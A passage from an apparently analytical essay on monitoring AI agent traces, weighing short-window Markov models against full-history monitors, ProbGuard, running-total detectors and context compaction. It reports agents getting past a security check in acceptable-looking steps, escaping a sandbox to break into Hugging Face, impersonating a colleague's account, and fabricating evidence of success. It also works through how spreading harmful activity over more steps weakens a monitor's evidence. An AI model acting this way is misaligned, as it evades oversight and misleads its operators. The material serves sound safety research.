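Every test described here depends on how the analyst turns behaviour into symbols. When Singer and colleagues replaced pages with topics, the Markov order they found changed from 0 to 2, although the clicks were the same. Having fewer symbols made tables of longer histories practical, but the result applies to memory of topics, and grouping the pages could have hidden a dependency between two particular ones.

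Merging states can also create memory. Zhao and colleagues analyse a first-order process with seven states, in which the observer sees only three symbols because some states look alike. The current symbol does not fully determine what can happen next, so earlier symbols help identify the hidden state. Some of an agent's apparent memory may likewise come from labels that are too coarse. If "tool call" covers both searches and payments, earlier steps will help predict what follows a tool call, but a more specific label might make those steps unnecessary.

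The simple test for V fails if the symbols are too coarse or too fine. If the trace records verification as a "tool call", and every run contains other tool calls, then every run contains that symbol whether or not verification took place. If each symbol includes the full text of the call, with the customer's name and the time, no symbol occurs in more than one run. The test works with one symbol for a successful verification and another for a failed attempt, because the refund rule treats these two events differently.

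## What short-memory models find in the traces of AI agents

Security researchers judged programs by short windows of their behaviour long before AI agents existed. Many of these windows were made of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for services such as opening a file. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by the short-range correlations in its system calls. This definition stayed stable during ordinary use, and departures from it revealed several common intrusions through sendmail and lpr, the standard Unix programs for mail and printing. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) found that short sequences of calls also separated normal from abnormal runs of several common Unix programs.

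The simplest detector of this kind slides a window of k calls along a run and flags any stretch that never occurs in the normal runs used for training. Suppose those runs contain "open, read" and "read, send", but never "open, read, send". A window of two calls would miss that sequence, so the detector needs a window of at least three. The necessary length depends on the intrusion, which the defender doesn't know in advance, and a very long window also flags many harmless sequences that are missing from the training runs.

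### One step of context

AI agents look like good candidates for the same approach, since most choose from a small set of tools. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried it on twelve public datasets of agent runs, from work such as software repair, web browsing and customer service. They translated every message into a symbol, such as "edit" or "get order details", using between 6 and 42 symbols per dataset.

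Their program first builds a tree with a separate branch for every sequence of steps in the training runs. It then merges all tree nodes that directly follow the same symbol and drops most transitions that occur only once. The resulting automaton has one state per symbol and one for the start, for a total of 7 to 43 states. The state depends only on the latest symbol, so the automaton is a first-order Markov model. Its predictions match those of an ordinary order-1 table with a start marker to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets.

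Even so, the automaton captures much of the order in the steps. In the researchers' tests, it rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of real runs whose steps had been shuffled. The researchers concede that traces with normal step-to-step statistics can pass.

On five of the datasets, Cho and colleagues compared the automaton with models that use more or less context. The table shows the average cross-entropy and the results for two of the five, SWE-agent and ATBench. SWE-agent contains 2,000 runs of an agent that repairs software, and ATBench contains 1,000 runs with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour.

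| Context | Average of five datasets | SWE-agent | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 bits | 2.85 bits | 2.80 bits |
| One step | 0.93 bits | 1.07 bits | 1.24 bits |
| Seven steps | 0.75 bits | 0.69 bits | 1.18 bits |

On average, the first step of context reduces cross-entropy by 1.51 bits, and the next six together reduce it by only another 0.18. Those six steps hardly help on ATBench, but they reduce cross-entropy on SWE-agent by more than a third.

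The first step of history helps largely by showing whether an action or a reply comes next. In the SWE-agent traces, the computer replies to each of the agent's actions, and these replies make up 49.9 per cent of all steps. Two replies never occur in a row in the automaton, so actions and replies must alternate almost perfectly. Knowing which comes next reduces the uncertainty about each step by about one bit.

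Cho and colleagues estimated the entropy of the next SWE-agent step directly. They found 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 with one step, 0.80 with two and 0.79 with three. (The first figure is lower than the 2.85 in the table, perhaps because the two analyses grouped the agent's commands differently.) When it is the agent's turn, a one-step window contains only the computer's reply, which nearly always has the same symbol whatever the agent did before. Nearly all of the 1.10-bit reduction from the first step therefore comes from turn-taking. The agent's previous action enters the window only with the second step, which lowers the entropy by another 0.26 bits.

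The researchers' conclusion that the preceding action mostly determines an agent's behaviour is too strong for SWE-agent. If the replies are almost entirely predictable, the 0.80 bits per step amount to about 1.6 bits for each of the agent's own actions. That is the uncertainty of a choice between about three equally likely options, compared with about five without any context.

The entropy barely changes between two steps and three, but older steps may still matter. As in the refund case, adding one step at a time can give no gain for hundreds of steps before reaching the one that matters. The paper's results also hint at further structure. An LSTM, which carries a state from step to step, reached 0.51 bits on SWE-agent with up to 50 steps of context. The paper describes the LSTM as within 0.05 bits of the best seven-step model on every shared dataset, but here the gap is 0.18 bits, as large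 as the average gain from steps two to seven. This gap is a reason to test longer windows, but it doesn't prove that steps beyond the seventh matter, because the two results come from different splits of the data and the LSTM can combine steps in ways that the seven-step model cannot.

A longer history also does not guarantee a better prediction. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini the beginning of a run by a retail customer-service agent, but no information about the agent's usual behaviour, and it predicted the next step correctly 27.6 per cent of the time. When they added the transition probabilities from the current state and the fifteen most common continuations, it was right 65.1 per cent of the time, though this figure may be inflated because they had chosen the prompt format on the same dataset. The transition table alone, tested on a larger sample of retail steps,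 was right 72.6 per cent of the time.

### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues then used the automaton to predict how runs turn out. They trained a classifier on each of the nine datasets for which they had outcome labels. AUROC on new runs ranged from 0.70 for a synthetic coding dataset to 0.94 for a simulated telecom helpdesk, and was 0.80 for SWE-agent. On ATBench, the only one of the nine with safety labels, it was 0.894.

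The other eight labels record whether the agent completed its task, not whether it behaved safely. An agent that gives up on a software bug has failed without doing harm, while a label for task success could count a run as good if the agent paid a refund to an unverified customer who asked for one.

The automaton has a truncated history, but the classifier built on it uses features that summarise the whole run. For each state, it receives the number of visits, the length of the messages and the rate of errors. It also receives measures of how behaviour changed during the run and five measures of how surprising the transitions were. In the refund case, a count of zero for V would show that the agent never verified the customer, however long ago it should have done so. The high AUROCs therefore don't show that a short window is enough.

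Cho and colleagues fitted one first-order Markov chain to successful SWE-agent runs and another to failed ones, then scored each new run by how much better one chain fitted it than the other. This score had an AUROC of only 0.63, compared with 0.81 for a simple classifier that used the totals for each state. A handful of statistics about the whole sequence, including its length, variety and amount of repetition, reached 0.78 without any information about the messages. Failing coding agents tend to repeat the same steps, which is easy to see over a whole run even when each single transition looks ordinary. On the synthetic coding dataset, though, the two-chain score did almost as well as the totals (0.71 against 0.72).

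The ATBench result needs the most care because it is the one that concerns safety. A simpler classifier that used only activity counts had an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. Another, which used differences between the transitions in safe and unsafe runs, reached 0.70. The full classifier reached 0.89. Message lengths and error rates probably account for part of that rise, but the classifier's greater flexibility may also contribute. ATBench is also a weak test of long memory because the median run has only two to three tool calls (Zavrak, 2026, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*), which leaves little room for long-range dependencies. Even the SWE-agent runs average fewer than 100 steps.

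Cho and colleagues tested whether more context would help by computing the five measures of surprise from the previous two steps instead of one. The mean AUROC fell by 0.021, so the second step did not improve these measures, but the classifier's other inputs stayed the same. There are also fewer examples of each two-step context, and the test did not include longer contexts.

One of their experiments does truncate the history. It scores a run from its last few transitions alone.

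| Transitions in the window | AUROC, SWE-agent | AUROC, synthetic coding dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.825 | 0.590 |

With ten transitions, the SWE-agent score is slightly higher than the 0.799 of the classifier that uses totals from the whole run. Cho and colleagues take this as support for monitoring live agents with a fixed-size window. However, the window in this experiment is the end of a finished run, where the outcome often shows. In their analysis of SWE-agent, the strongest single predictor of success was whether the run ended with the agent submitting its repair, information that a window in the middle of a run would not contain. The scores were also still rising at ten transitions on both datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how long a window would need to be.

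### A monitor that flags almost every run

To test the automaton on runs in progress, Cho and colleagues built a monitor with two rules, one based on how much the agent repeats itself and the other on how few different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor raised an alarm, on average, 32 per cent of the way through a run. It caught 95.5 per cent of failing runs, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were correct. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.904.

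This result is less impressive than it sounds because 84.3 per cent of all the runs failed. As the paper acknowledges, a monitor that flagged every run without looking at it would have an F1 of 0.914. The published rates also imply many false alarms. Of every 1,000 runs, 843 fail, and the monitor flags about 805 of them. Since 85.9 per cent of its alarms are correct, it must also flag about 132 of the 157 successful runs, or 84 per cent. Stopping every flagged run would therefore save a great deal of computing time but lose most of the successful repairs.

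The same approach did somewhat better on simulated airline customer service, with an F1 of 0.776 compared with about 0.75 for flagging everything. On retail customer service, its alarms were correct slightly less often than random ones would have been. A stricter setting may be more useful in practice. When Cho and colleagues raised the threshold for repetition on SWE-agent, the monitor caught only 11.3 per cent of failures but raised no false alarms in the test.

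The AUROC is a better measure of the signal available early in a run because it doesn't depend on how common failure is. It was 0.66 for features from the first quarter of each SWE-agent run, 0.73 for the first half and 0.77 for the whole run. These figures may be a little optimistic because the researchers cut each run at a fraction of its final length, so the number of steps before the cut can indicate how long the run eventually lasted. Length alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.66.

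### States that carry a distant fact

A first-order chain can carry information about the distant past if its states describe more than the latest step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict safety violations. Its example is a household agent that has put water on to boil when it receives a second request, such as fetching a package from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

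An expert first writes predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the agent and its surroundings. Here there are three: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state. In the dangerous state, the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and the time limit has passed.

ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain over these states from recorded runs. If state i occurred n_i times and state j came next n_ij times, the usual estimate of the transition probability is

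(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where k_i is the number of transitions from i that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 to each count prevents a possible transition from getting probability zero just because it is missing from the recordings.

At each step of a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will never reach the dangerous one. Suppose the stove is on and the agent is away. At each step, the agent goes back and finishes cooking with probability 0.6, exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays away. The chance that it exceeds the limit first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent, so the probability of staying safe is about 86 per cent. If the operator requires at least 90 per cent, the monitor intervenes. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt, which gives the agent a chance to return in time.

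The agent may have turned on the stove hundreds of steps earlier, and its recent steps may not show this. But "the stove is on" remains true until someone turns the stove off, so the current state still contains that fact. For the refund agent, the predicates could be "the customer is verified" and "the agent has issued a refund without verification".

Deadlines work in a similar way. One traffic rule in the ProbGuard experiments requires a car to stop within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, of seeing a yellow light at a stop line. The monitor starts a countdown when the light appears and includes the remaining time in the state. The countdown needs 103 values, including one for "no deadline pending" and one for "violated". A monitor with a plain window would have to store the last 100 cycles.

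The method depends on a reliable source for each predicate. In these experiments, simulators provide the necessary information about the surroundings. A company would have to record the result of an identity check as well as the agent's attempt at one. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence.

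### What the early warnings cost

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car run by neural networks and handwritten rules instead of a language model. They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs and measured how long before a violation the monitor first warned of it. The table covers seven scenarios. A higher threshold makes the monitor intervene sooner.

| Required probability of staying safe | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
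|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor gave useful warnings in several scenarios with no false alarms, but in three of the seven the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so it is not evidence that the monitor could distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones that far ahead.

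The household experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Here the cost of caution appears in the share of tasks that the agent completed.

| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
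| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard's strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks. However, a warning works only if the agent responds to it, because ProbGuard still lets the agent choose its next action.

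Thirty runs are too few for the statistical guarantee that Wang, Wei and colleagues derive. Even its weaker version requires between 185 and 1,016 runs to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. More data would not fix a poor choice of predicates. If the expert forgets to include the stove, the same state covers both a harmless absence and a dangerous one, and the chain averages over the two. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this error. They also didn't measure how much protection each predicate provides, for example by removing "the stove is on" and rerunning the tests.

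Cho and colleagues come closest to such a test. They reran ProbGuard on five of their own datasets, which had no predicates, and used the agent's latest activity as the state. With the best of 20 settings for each dataset, its mean AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own classifier. This shows how little a chain over raw steps can predict, but it is not a fair trial of ProbGuard, which relies on its predicates. The gap more likely comes from the message lengths, error rates and other inputs to their classifier than from the more meaningful states of their automaton. Cho and colleagues partly credit those states, but both methods have essentially one state per activity in this comparison.

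### The order of steps and their content

Zavrak's study shows that a monitor can miss attacks if it does not read the content of an agent's tool calls. The study uses RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. In the attacked sessions, an attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Zavrak trained the same kind of neural network on two descriptions of these sessions. One contained the name of each tool, a numerical code for its inputs and the length of its response. The other represented the text of the inputs and responses. On tasks that were absent from the training data, the AUROC was 0.64 without the text and 0.92 with it.

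Both networks also received the links between consecutive calls, so this is not a direct comparison of order with content. A classifier based on decision trees reached 0.975 from the average and maximum of the text representations over the whole session, which contain no information about order. This suggests that order mattered little here. But the attacks in this benchmark alter content by design, so they can't show how well a monitor would detect an attack made up of ordinary calls in a forbidden order. All the attacked sessions also came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

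Cho and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though for task failure rather than attacks. They gave the same simple classifier either the sequence of symbols alone or the totals for each state, which include message lengths and error rates. The AUROC was 0.793 for the symbols and 0.813 for the totals on SWE-agent, and 0.703 and 0.718 on the synthetic coding dataset. The extra information helped only slightly, perhaps because a stuck agent repeats the same actions, which the symbols already show. If the refund agent skips verification, the symbols also show the mistake, because V is missing from the sequence. But if it verifies the wrong person, the sequence looks normal and only the content of the call reveals the mistake.

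Zavrak also found that including sessions from the same tasks in both the training and the test data can greatly inflate a detector's score. Without text, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the classifier could learn which tools belong to which task. With text, it rose from 0.89 to 0.99 for the same type of network. This may affect the results of Cho and colleagues, who assigned individual runs to training and test sets at random. Their customer-service datasets contain runs of the same tasks by four language models, so many test runs probably had close counterparts in the training data. Part of the 0.94 for the telecom helpdesk may therefore come from recognising which tasks are hard.

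## Whether a short window can catch a plan spread over many steps

The refund agent breaks one rule at one step. A harmful plan can instead consist of many ordinary actions, such as reading files, opening accounts and sending messages, that together produce a result nobody would have approved. The argument that a short window will miss such a plan has four premises:

1. Each step of the plan is acceptable on its own.
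2. The evidence that sets the plan apart from permitted work does not fit into one window.
3. Nothing inside the window carries the missing evidence forward.
4. The monitor's verdict depends on the window alone.

If all four are true, the monitor cannot catch the plan without also raising alarms about permitted work. At any moment in the harmful run, the window contains no forbidden step, no forbidden combination of steps and no note that reveals what happened earlier. The same window can therefore occur in a permitted run. As in the refund case, the monitor cannot tell the two runs apart from that window, so it must give both the same verdict.

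The argument does not cover how often the same window occurs in permitted runs. If it is equally common in permitted and harmful runs, the monitor does no better than chance. If it is slightly more common in harmful runs, each window is weak evidence of harm, and the evidence from many windows may add up. The argument also no longer applies if an operator makes any one of its premises false.

### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

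OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the best-known case. The company had given some employees access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to obtain them, though they were private. A security check blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the check through further steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome.

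OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory instead of single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. But it published no rates, so outsiders cannot tell what share the safeguards caught or how often they interrupted harmless work. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the longer history from that of the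 other changes.

The incident supports the premise that acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable outcome, but it is weaker evidence that a short window would have missed the plan. The model wrote openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the check. A monitor that read one of those remarks would have needed little history. OpenAI's argument is strongest against controls that check each action alone and ignore the reasoning around it.

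*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes test cases in which a harmful plan is spread over many steps. One of its strategies divides a harmful objective into subtasks that look harmless.

Whether a step is acceptable also depends on how narrow the operator's rules are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. After the first few of those turns, a short window would have shown only an agent waiting. But the task gave the agent no reason to edit user accounts, so a rule against editing them would have blocked the renaming without any memory of earlier steps. Narrow permissions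 do not help against a plan that uses only actions the task requires.

### How far back the evidence lies

Wang, Wen and their team also studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and identified the earliest fault that led to the final failure in each. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the fault typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure appeared after a further 67 per cent.

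Many of the runs were short, so the evidence was often closer to the failure than these percentages suggest. The median distance from fault to failure was 5.5 steps, so a window of ten steps would have covered both in at least half of the runs. The median was 18 steps in one of the systems, Magentic-One, and the longest distance in the collection was 126.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A window containing both statements would have been enough to expose that mistake. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence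 could have caught 74 per cent of the failures, but they based this on reading the traces and did not rerun the agents with such a judge.

A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not measured how well it agrees with human annotators on the full set of labels. In 59 per cent of the 88 runs, the first fault it identified was within one step of a human label for the decisive mistake. More importantly, the faults were mistakes, not harmful plans. In 92 runs, no action touched a system shared with anyone else. An agent pursuing a forbidden goal might leave less evidence against itself, or none.

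*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined 1,184 failed runs of single coding agents, with two people checking every label. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the run became impossible to rescue around step 12, and the first visible sign appeared around step 16.

In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. At step 20, a model that saw only the previous ten steps would have seen the agent writing web pages without errors. At step 23, an error message revealed the mistake, and a window of one step would have been enough to detect it. A short window can therefore catch some early errors eventually, but catching them before the agent builds on them may require a longer one.

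Zhao and colleagues also tested a monitor that read everything up to a given step and judged whether the run was already beyond rescue. It identified 18.2 per cent of the runs that were beyond rescue when given only the task's name, and 28.8 per cent when also given the task's main requirements. The gain was largest where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3 to 22 per cent. Where the agent's surroundings had caused the failure, the figure rose only from 38 to 42 per cent, because such failures are visible in the agent's behaviour.

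So even a complete record of the agent's steps was of little use without the rule they had broken. That rule is usually in the first message of a run, outside a short window, but an operator can easily attach it to every window. This helps only with rules that the operator has written down. Even with the requirements and the whole history up to that point, the monitor missed about 71 per cent of the runs that could no longer be recovered.

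Strong evidence can also be rare. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Across five datasets of conversations and agent runs, the models rated 4.7 to 11.3 per cent of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59 to 84 per cent of the way through. The faults may still have begun earlier, since the ratings probably favour turns where a failure shows over turns where it starts. If only one turn in twenty is highly relevant, a window of ten turns will often contain none.

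### What the agent carries along

An agent's own context is also limited, so a plan that continues for thousands of steps must persist in something the agent can still read, unless the agent would arrive at the same plan again each time. Agents restate their goals, write notes and leave changed files behind. When the context is nearly full, the software around the agent usually has the model summarise its work, discards the older messages and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. A monitor that reads the agent's current context also reads the summary, so even a short window may contain information about much earlier steps.

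Compaction mostly preserves what the agent needs to continue. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The agents' goals and progress survived compaction, partly because the agents could reread their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software's instructions explicitly called for summaries that kept such constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

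The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. A monitor relying on such a summary can see a reasonable goal and steady progress towards it, but miss the instruction that makes the next step wrong. A summary of the refund agent's work might record that the customer wants her money back but omit that the agent must verify her first.

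Estimates of the loss vary. In the same real sessions, 81 per cent of all instructions survived, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an average of only 17 per cent in a test suite called ConPACT. The suite comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which inserted constraints into conversations, tool use and long research tasks, and collected naturally occurring ones from coding runs. Salle and colleagues point out that this work used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows. In either case, a separate program can preserve most of the constraints by extracting them and attaching them to the summary.

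*Governance Decay* (2026) shows that losing one sentence from an agent's context can change its behaviour. None of the tested models violated a policy that was in full view, but after a single compaction of the context they violated it in 30 per cent of cases. The violation rate was zero in the 90 cases where the summary kept the policy and 38 per cent in the 315 where it did not. In a further test, one model broke the policy 60 per cent of the time after reading a summary without it, and never after reading the same summary with the policy restored. These experiments tested agents, not monitors, but a monitor that has the policy in its window can compare it with the agent's next step.

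A summary can also keep a claim but drop the restrictions on its use, so the claim seems to carry more authority than its source had. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In the refund case, "the customer says she is verified" might become "the customer is verified", which would leave a false account of the past in the window.

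The agent's own reports are least reliable when a run has gone wrong, which is when they matter most. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success on made-up evidence in 26 per cent of failed runs, and that 84 per cent of these fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer be saved. A record written by the refund software does not have this weakness, because the agent cannot edit it.

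A model can also carry a plan forward in its written reasoning, as in the case OpenAI described in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. The company tests for this during training and before release. A monitor that relies on such remarks will fail if the model stops making them.

Changes to files and accounts last longer than remarks, but a trace shows them only when the agent looks at them. The account named "Alex Turner" kept its false name to the end of the run, so a monitor with access to the company's user directory could have found it there after 81 turns or 8,000.

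A short window is enough when a reliable source puts the deciding fact into every window, or into the one where the agent makes the decision, but someone has to know in advance which fact that is. If nobody foresaw the plan, the agent's notes may still reveal the goal, since the agent needs it. The notes are less likely to mention a restriction that the agent can ignore and still finish the task.

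### Evidence that adds up

A monitor can also keep its short window and add up the results. Suppose half of an agent's steps are normally database searches, but the share rises to 56 per cent when the agent is secretly assembling a list of customers. Each step then provides, on average, about 0.01 bit of evidence for the harmful explanation. The table shows what happens when a monitor counts the searches and treats the steps as independent.

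| Steps counted | Average evidence in a harmful run | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bit | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.1 bit | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.996 |

Ten bits multiply the odds about a thousandfold. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a typical harmful run would bring the monitor from strong confidence that nothing is wrong to roughly even odds. (How many false alarms an operator can afford at that point is a separate question.)

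Each of the 1,000 steps adds a little evidence of the plan, and no particular step is essential. A model with a very short window can therefore catch the plan, because it can judge each step on its own and the judgements can be added to a running total. That total takes only ten bits to store, but it carries information from all 1,000 steps, so the verdict no longer depends on the window alone.

An agent can reduce the total evidence by working more slowly. The 56 per cent share amounts to 60 extra searches in 1,000 steps. If the agent spreads the same 60 searches over 4,000 steps of otherwise normal work, the total falls from about 10 bits to 2.6, and the AUROC falls from 0.996 to 0.91. A longer run gives the monitor more evidence only if the amount of harmful activity also grows.

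The monitor also needs information about whether harmful runs contain more or fewer searches than normal runs. A common alternative is to learn normal behaviour and add up how surprising each step is, measured by the number of bits needed to encode it. That would fail completely in this example, because a search and any other step each have a probability of one half and so take one bit to encode. The total over 1,000 steps is 1,000 bits however often the agent searches.

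Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested running totals of surprise on agents. The method, called CUSUM, updates a total S at each step by the rule

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − κ),

where z measures how unusual the step is compared with normal runs. The allowance κ keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the floor at zero prevents a long stretch of normal behaviour from offsetting a later problem.

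Dubey compared a detector of this kind with one that scored each step separately, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults. The accumulating detector's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run continued for at most three steps after the fault, and 40 points higher when it continued for nine or more. This detector also used a neural network with its own state, so the accumulated total does not account for the whole difference. On a dataset from another research group, it caught 51 per cent of failures that left at least nine steps, compared with 17 per cent for the simpler method. Neither detector caught any of the failures that left three or fewer steps, which made up 61 per cent of all failures in that dataset.

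None of the study's monitors that relied on surprise at single steps detected slow changes of goal, although the totals were meant to catch gradual change. One likely reason is that the model predicts each step from the ones just before it, so each step of a slow change looks normal. The allowance, κ, can also hide a slow change. If κ corresponds to 0.05 bit and a plan adds only 0.01 bit per step, the total keeps falling back to zero, however long the plan continues.

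When the verdict depends on only one or a few steps, evidence is sparse and adding up surprise may not help. In the refund case, a model that can see the start of the run gives V and W equal odds at step 5, so either takes one bit to encode. The refund takes another bit because a refusal was equally likely. A legitimate refund and a forbidden one therefore both total two bits.

An operator could replace surprise with points, giving −1 for V and +1 for R, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 1. If each run has one request, this flags every forbidden refund and no legitimate one. But it works only because the operator already knew that V mattered, and the total is another way to store the verification bit. Under the CUSUM rule, the same points would also flag legitimate refunds, because the floor at zero erases the −1 at once.

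Dubey also tested programs that check specific facts from the whole run. They recalculate the agent's final figure from the results its tools returned and confirm that it made every required call, much as a refund monitor would check for V. On one set of runs, these checks caught 96 per cent of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54 per cent and flagged 11 of the 63. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in that set, but on 120 later runs the unchanged checks still caught 93 per cent of failures with no false alarms. The checks work only for tasks where someone can list the required calls in advance.

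A monitor can also learn from past runs which steps to remember. Baidya and colleagues' system scores each turn as it happens and keeps the few highest scores, however old they are. This raised the best accuracy on long customer-support conversations from 69.5 to 81.3 per cent, but by only two points on a benchmark of agents using apps. Both versions received a numerical description of the whole conversation up to that turn, so the comparison does not show what a truncated history would have missed. A few stored scores also cannot replace an explicit check for an omission. When the refund agent fails to verify a customer, it is doing ordinary work at that step, which gives the monitor no reason to score it highly.

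OpenAI's later system combines a limited view with access to the full history. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, a reviewing model reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The reviewer does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, both during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for frontier models and during internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read the transcripts from before the summaries and reconstruct what happened.

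Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company replayed an incident from July 2026, in which its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The company did this reconstruction itself, and no independent validation has been published. The result is also weak evidence that the system would catch a plan in which every recent stretch looks normal, because an escape is conspicuous. The investigator could recognise such a plan from the full history, but it starts work only after the reviewer has found something suspicious. OpenAI does check a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first automatic screening, but that sample goes to the reviewer rather than straight to the investigator.

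## What monitors gain and lose by following the whole run

An operator who doesn't want to lose the distant past can keep it available in four ways. A language model can read the full trace. It can read overlapping segments, with a later step that combines the reports on them. It can keep a running summary and update it as the run goes on. Or a program can store explicit state, such as the current state of a rule automaton or a log of key events. (OpenAI's reviewer and investigator combine a recent view with the full trace.)

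Suppose a monitor checks a 900-step refund run every 50 steps, and any segments overlap by ten steps.

| Method | What the monitor loses | Steps it reads in total | The refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, reread at each check | Nothing, until the trace exceeds the model's input limit | 8,550 | V is in the input, but the model has to find it |
| Overlapping segments | Links between distant segments, unless the reports mention both ends | About 1,070, plus 18 reports | V and R are in different segments |
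| Running summary | Anything that a rewrite leaves out | 900, plus the summary at each check | Works if every rewrite keeps the verification |
| Explicit state | Everything the designer did not choose to record | 900 | One bit, set at V and checked at R |

Doubling the run to 1,800 steps roughly doubles the reading for three of the methods but nearly quadruples it for the full trace, to 33,300 steps. The operator could have a model read the full trace only once, at the end, but by then the agent has paid the refund. Checks at fixed intervals may also come too late. To prevent a forbidden refund, the monitor has to check before the payment goes out, whichever method it uses.

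### The context a model accepts and the context it uses

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can accept as input. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats finding a fact in that input, combining many facts, and reasoning in several steps as separate abilities, each of which can fail at a different length.

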